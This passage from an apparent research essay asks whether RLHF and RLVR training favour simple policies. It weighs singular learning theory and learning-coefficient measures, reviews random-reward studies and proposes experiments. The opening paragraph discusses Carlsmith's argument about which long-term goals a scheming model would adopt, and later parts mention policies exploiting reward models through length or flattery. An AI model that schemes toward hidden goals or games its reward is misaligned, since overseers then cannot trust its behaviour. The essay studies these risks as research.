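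Carlsmith also points out that, on this argument, if training selected very strongly for simplicity and its path did not matter, a schemer should end up with one of the simplest possible long-term goals, even one unrelated to its training. A model trained to collect gold coins might want to maximise the amount of hydrogen in the universe. Carlsmith finds this implausible and expects a goal closer to what the model encountered in training, such as collecting gold for all time. But if encountering a goal in training makes it simpler to adopt, the same should be true of the goal the developers intended, which the model encounters throughout training.

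## What experiments would decide the question?

Both sides of the argument about whether AI models will scheme can appeal to simplicity because they have no agreed way to measure it. To avoid the same problem in experiments on RLHF, researchers have to choose a measure of simplicity and work out what the loss-and-simplicity account predicts before they train the model.

### Could the account be wrong?

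Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, argues in *My criticism of singular learning theory* that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. A Bayesian learner prefers parameter regions with a low learning coefficient, but whether those regions contain intuitively simple functions depends on how the model maps parameters to functions.

Skalse gives the example of a model that fits polynomials and forms some of their coefficients by multiplying several parameters, and says that it is biased toward $x^4$ over the constant 1. The two solutions have equal learning coefficients in that example, but they differ in a smaller model, $f(x) = a^3 + bx^4$. If the data come from the constant 1, the loss near the solution behaves like $(a-1)^2 + b^2$, so the learning coefficient is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the data come from $x^4$, the loss behaves like $a^6 + (b-1)^2$, and the coefficient is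 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3, which makes $x^4$ simpler than a constant by this measure.

Skalse thinks a low learning coefficient probably goes with a simple function in neural networks. But that is an extra assumption, and anyone who makes it can explain generalisation without the rest of the theory.

The mathematician Daniel Murfet, who later co-wrote Elliott and colleagues' study, replied that the theory is about a different kind of complexity, namely how hard it is to refine a nearly correct parameter setting in a given architecture as data accumulate. Murfet agreed that the theory does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise well on real data. He thinks it is valuable for explaining sudden changes during training, and Skalse accepts that it may help there.

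In most arguments about RLHF, people decide by intuition that a rule such as "longer is better" is simple and assume that its learning coefficient must be low. Skalse's objection applies to these arguments, but not to a researcher who measures the learning coefficient in a real network and uses it to predict which solution training will find.

Besides choosing the measure, researchers need to decide in advance on the estimator's settings, the number of constants they will fit, and the results they will count as failures. Otherwise, a failed prediction can be blamed on something else. Elliott and colleagues point out that changing the prior can delay or remove a predicted switch, and they leave it to experiments to determine whether the terms missing from their formula matter. Gradient descent may also depart from Bayesian inference. Wurgaft and colleagues set a good example in their pre-training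 study by fitting three constants and then predicting results in conditions they had left out of the fit.

Excess description length is easy to specify in advance for behaviours that a model can learn from labels. Donoway and colleagues compute it from ordinary training logs and a test set. It depends on the order of the examples, so they recommend using the same order throughout or averaging over several orders.

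Other researchers have carried out parts of the six tests below. The full designs are new proposals.

### Tracking complexity through an RLHF run

The most direct test would estimate the learning coefficient of a small language model throughout RLHF, with the reward model, the prompts and the KL coefficient $\beta$ held fixed. The estimate should use the whole objective, including the KL penalty. It compares the objective at a checkpoint only with its value at nearby weights, so it does not require the best possible value, which nobody can calculate for free text.

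Using multiple-choice questions, as Dierking and colleagues did, would reduce the noise further. They ran RLHF 36 times, in sets of six. The runs in each set used the same questions, prompts and answer options and differed only in the reward model. Repeating a set and estimating complexity for each run would show how much complexity depends on the reward.

The account gives a different reading to each combination of changes:

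| Shortfall from the best policy | Learning coefficient | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | The predicted trade |
| Stays the same | Falls | Allowed, as a simpler version of the same policy |
| Falls | Falls | A Bayesian learner would have switched sooner, so the optimiser caused the delay |
| Stays the same or rises | Rises | Contradicts the account |

Elliott and colleagues saw the first two combinations on their grid. The third may well occur in RLHF, which may simplify the model by narrowing its answers. A control run with random rewards would also help. If complexity rises by the same amount in that run, a better fit does not explain the rise.

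These readings apply only on plateaus, where training has nearly stopped improving the policy. Elsewhere, small changes to the weights may improve the objective, and the estimate can be negative. Comparing runs with different values of $\beta$ is also harder than comparing settings on the grid, because changing $\beta$ in RLHF changes the best policy. The grid's best policies are the same for every discount factor between 0 and 1, so Elliott and colleagues could evaluate agents from different settings on one regret function. Nobody appears to have estimated the learning coefficient during reinforcement learning of a language model.

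### Forcing a switch between two rules

The free energy formula predicts how much data a learner needs before it switches from a simple rule to a more accurate one. To test this on a reward model, researchers could build a set of comparisons in which a simple rule, such as preferring the longer answer, usually agrees with a more complex rule that is always right. They would train a separate reward model on each rule, estimate both learning coefficients on these comparisons, and publish the predicted switching point. Then they would train new reward models on datasets of increasing size to see whether they switch near that point.

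Suppose labelers choose the better answer 80% of the time. The table shows, for two differences in the learning coefficient, when the preference should switch.

| Share of comparisons where the rules disagree | Extra loss of the simple rule (nats) | Switch if the difference is 50 | Switch if the difference is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.073 | 6,000 | 13,000 |
| 1% | 0.0082 | 68,000 | 145,000 |

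Varying only the share of disagreements would be a weak test. If the gap in complexity is 50, the switch comes after about 600 disagreements in one case and 680 in the other, so a learner that simply needed several hundred counter-examples would behave almost identically. A stronger test would compare several pairs of rules with different gaps in complexity. The account fails if pairs with larger measured gaps do not switch later.

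The switch should also be sudden. With 10% disagreements and a difference of 50, a Bayesian learner's probability for the complex rule rises from 1% to 99% within about 140 comparisons. However, the switching point would vary between datasets with a standard deviation of about 460 comparisons, because each dataset contains different comparisons by chance. Researchers should therefore add comparisons to one dataset a few at a time, then repeat the procedure with other datasets. If they drew a new dataset for each size, a sudden switch would look gradual.

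A real reward model may instead shift weight smoothly from length to quality. This would not refute the formula, because the formula compares separate minima of the loss. To check that the rules are separate minima, researchers could continue training a reward model that follows the simple rule on a large mixed dataset. If it immediately starts to shift towards the complex rule, that pair of rules cannot be used to test the prediction.

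Cruz and colleagues' experiment with two cues is the closest to such a test for a policy, but they did not predict switching points. Nobody appears to have tried this with human comparisons.

### Two routes to the same target

RLHF with a KL penalty aims at a known distribution, $\pi^*$, so a model could also learn that distribution by ordinary next-token prediction. Researchers could sample from $\pi^*$ by keeping each of the reference model's responses with probability $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. They would then train one copy of the reference model on these samples by maximum likelihood and another with RLHF.

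The important comparison is on new prompts, after both copies have come equally close to $\pi^*$ on the training prompts. Two RLHF runs with different random seeds will also differ somewhat, which gives a baseline. If the RLHF and maximum-likelihood models agree as closely as two RLHF models do, the shared objective is enough to explain how they generalise, at least in that setting. If they disagree more, the training method also affects how they generalise, and the target and the architecture would not be enough to predict what RLHF learns.

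Filtering becomes impractical when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 0.1$, a response whose reward is 1 below the maximum passes the filter about once in 22,000 attempts, and a response 2 below passes about once in 485 million. For prompts with only a few possible answers, researchers can calculate $\pi^*$ directly instead.

Such prompts would also show why the routes differ. Researchers could train two models to minimise the KL divergence exactly, one in each direction, without sampling responses. If the two models differ, the direction of the divergence must be the cause. Any difference between exact and ordinary RLHF must come from learning on sampled responses.

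Existing comparisons of supervised fine-tuning with RLHF or DPO do not give both methods the same target. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) reports pre-training a small model on text from several artificial random generators, then training it to favour one generator with either supervised fine-tuning or DPO. DPO changed the model's predictions for all the generators and even lowered the probability of text from the favoured one. But the two methods had different optima, because DPO rewards a gap between winning and losing text, whereas supervised fine-tuning imitates the favoured text. Dierking and colleagues also started supervised fine-tuning and RLHF from the same base model, but their supervised runs used hard labels instead of samples from $\pi^*$.

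### One reward, different base models

If simplicity depends on what a pre-trained model already represents, the same reward should produce different behaviour in different base models, and researchers should be able to predict that behaviour. They could continue pre-training two copies of a model on different texts, so that cue A is easier for one copy to learn and cue B is easier for the other. Before any reinforcement learning, they would confirm this ranking by measuring excess description length. They would then train both copies on a reward that a model can earn by following either cue. The account predicts that each copy will follow the cue that is easier for it, and it fails if both follow the same cue.

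The two copies should also show the competing behaviours equally often at the start. Otherwise the more frequent behaviour may win only because reinforcement learning samples it more.

In RLVR experiments, base models that start with the same accuracy can improve by very different amounts. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo 2 7B, an open model, on synthetic arithmetic problems. With the same rewards for correct answers, two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% accuracy reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs. Both had the same architecture and number of parameters, so only their earlier training can explain the difference.

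Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained models on eight mathematics problems. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct reached nearly its highest training reward after 55 steps, by which point it had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. Llama models often memorised the answers and wrote steps that did not support them. The share of a model's answers that had supporting steps before reinforcement learning helped predict whether it would generalise, but the variety of its answers did not.

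Rahman and colleagues then changed the base model directly. After fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, Llama 3.2 3B learned to generalise from scarce data and from noisy rewards, and further pre-training on mathematics strengthened the effect. Fine-tuning on final solutions alone did not work. Perhaps memorising eight answers was simpler than solving the problems for the original Llama, but not for models that already had the methods. However, that explanation came after the result, and nobody measured the complexity of either strategy beforehand.

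### Rewards that carry no information

Training on random rewards would remove fit from the trade-off between fit and simplicity. If a coin toss decides the reward for each response, every policy has the same expected reward. Mao and colleagues proved that such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. An idealised Bayesian learner could still drift because some responses are rewarded more often by chance, but the direction should vary from run to run. With a KL penalty, the best policy is the reference model. If the policy changes in the same direction across many runs, the cause must be the base model or the optimiser.

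Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran this kind of experiment with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 started at 49.4% and rose by 29.1 points with correct rewards, 24.1 points with rewards for a particular wrong answer to each question, and 21.4 points with random rewards. The random and wrong-answer rewards usually had little effect on Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse.

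Qwen often wrote Python code while reasoning, although it could not run the code. The share of answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90% during training. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. At those accuracies, using code in every answer would have added only 11.5 points, less than the actual gain, so something else must have improved too.

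In a later version, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a feature of GRPO and PPO that limits how far an update can raise a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at probability 0.5 can gain 0.1, but one at 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Clipping could therefore strengthen behaviors learned in pre-training without any useful reward.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their Qwen runs, and accuracy often rose when they turned it off. They also saw gains in a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model. They argue that strong models suffer less because random rewards fall on fewer wrong answers. For a group of $G$ responses of which $c$ are correct, they measure the expected damage as

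$$\frac{c\,(G-c)}{G}$$

The number of correct responses times the number of incorrect ones, divided by the total, is 4 when 8 of 16 responses are correct. It is 1.75 when either 14 or 2 are correct, so it does not distinguish strong models from very weak ones. It measures useful signal, which random rewards don't supply, so it cannot explain why a model improves when trained on them.

The model may also have already seen the test. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that training the Qwen model on newly generated calculations gave steady improvement only when the rewards were correct. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes much of the gain to memorised answers. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise the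 baselines in such studies, arguing that claimed gains in reasoning should at least beat what a few examples in the prompt can achieve without training.

Contamination cannot fully explain the gains, because Mao and colleagues also found gains on synthetic problems. They also trained two OLMo 2 checkpoints on the same responses with the same random rewards. One came from the end of the main pre-training stage, and the other from shortly after the start of mid-training, which uses more carefully selected data.

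| Model that wrote the responses | Mean gain, earlier checkpoint (points) | Mean gain, later checkpoint (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set of responses, so their quality cannot be the whole explanation. The prompt also mattered in another experiment, where Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs, but it never exceeded 23% without the instruction.

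The gains varied across runs. In the most successful setting, accuracy rose by an average of 26.8 points from 13.5%, but most of the gain came from four of the eight runs. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. A model that starts at 13.5% has much more room to rise than to fall, so random drift could produce a positive average. The experiments show that a small, uninformed change can sometimes bring out a large ability. This is consistent with the ability being simple relative to the base model, but it does not show that training is biased toward simple policies.

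One RLHF experiment, which nobody appears to have tried, could randomly shuffle the winners and losers in the human comparisons before training the reward model. Although the labels would be random, the trained model would give the same answer the same score each time, so a policy could learn to exploit its scores. Researchers would train many reward models on different shuffles and measure how strongly each one's scores depended on length, flattery and other features. Shuffled labels favour neither long nor short answers on average, so the strength of the dependence would matter more than its direction. If the loss-and-simplicity account is right, features that are simple by the chosen measure should influence the scores most.

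### Comparing trained policies with the posterior

Researchers could adapt Mingard and colleagues' experiment with image classifiers to reinforcement learning. They would train thousands of small agents from different random weights, sample other policies from the generalised posterior, and compare how often each behaviour appears in the two groups in situations absent from training. This would test how well the posterior describes the policies that gradient descent finds, which Elliott and colleagues left open.

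Their grid would be a good place to start. They already sort policies automatically, assigning each one to a phase if it is close enough to that phase's ideal behaviour. However, they trained only 14 or 15 agents in each of twelve settings. Even with 1,000 agents, they could estimate the frequency of a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time only to within about a third of its true value.

Researchers could match the posterior's number of trajectories $n$ to a stage of training by choosing the $n$ at which the sampled policies have the same average regret as the trained agents. The frequencies of the different behaviours would then be a prediction, since they weren't used to choose $n$. If many agents head for the corner at a stage where the sampled policies almost never do, the path of gradient descent matters more than the account allows.

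Extending this to RLHF requires a prior centred on the pre-trained weights, and the width of that prior could determine the result. Experimenters could fix the width in advance by choosing the value at which random changes to the weights raise the pre-training loss by a set amount. Sampling is also difficult because standard methods move through parameter space in small steps and rarely cross between basins, so the samples might describe only the basin where they started.

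### Practical obstacles

Estimates of the learning coefficient are hardest to check in large transformers, the models that matter most, because no exact values are available for them. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) compares estimates with exact values for linear networks. Even there, the right step size for the random changes to the weights depends on more than model size, so settings that work for one network may fail for another. Carroll and colleagues tested a range of step sizes on a few runs and looked for a plateau where the estimate stopped changing. This is sensible, but researchers who choose the plateau after seeing the main results could still pick one that gives the answer they want.

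The formula may also be inaccurate at realistic scales. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that with finite data the formula's errors could be very large, perhaps exponentially large in something like the number of parameters. Even with a perfect estimate of the learning coefficient, the formula might therefore predict the wrong policy.

Computing time limits how many checkpoints anyone can measure. For each estimate, Carroll and colleagues used eight sequences of 4,000 steps, 32,000 in total, and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each. Even for very small models, the estimates took about one hour per training run on a specialised AI chip. Hoogland and colleagues needed up to 72 hours of processor time per run for their small regression transformers. Mao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs lasted only 500 updates, so one estimate with Carroll and colleagues'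 settings would take 64 times as many steps as the training.

Reinforcement learning adds to the computation required because each small change to the weights creates a slightly different policy, which would write different responses. Researchers can generate new responses at every step, which is slow, or reweight old ones, which gives noisy estimates for long answers. The first experiments should therefore use short answers, even though this makes them less like commercial RLHF.

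If human judges reward confident wrong answers, an experimenter who assumes they reward correctness could mistake the policy's errors for a preference for simplicity. A fixed "gold" reward model, like the one Gao and colleagues used, avoids this confusion because the experimenter knows exactly what earns a reward. Later experiments could replace it with human comparisons on questions whose correct answers the researchers know and the judges do not.
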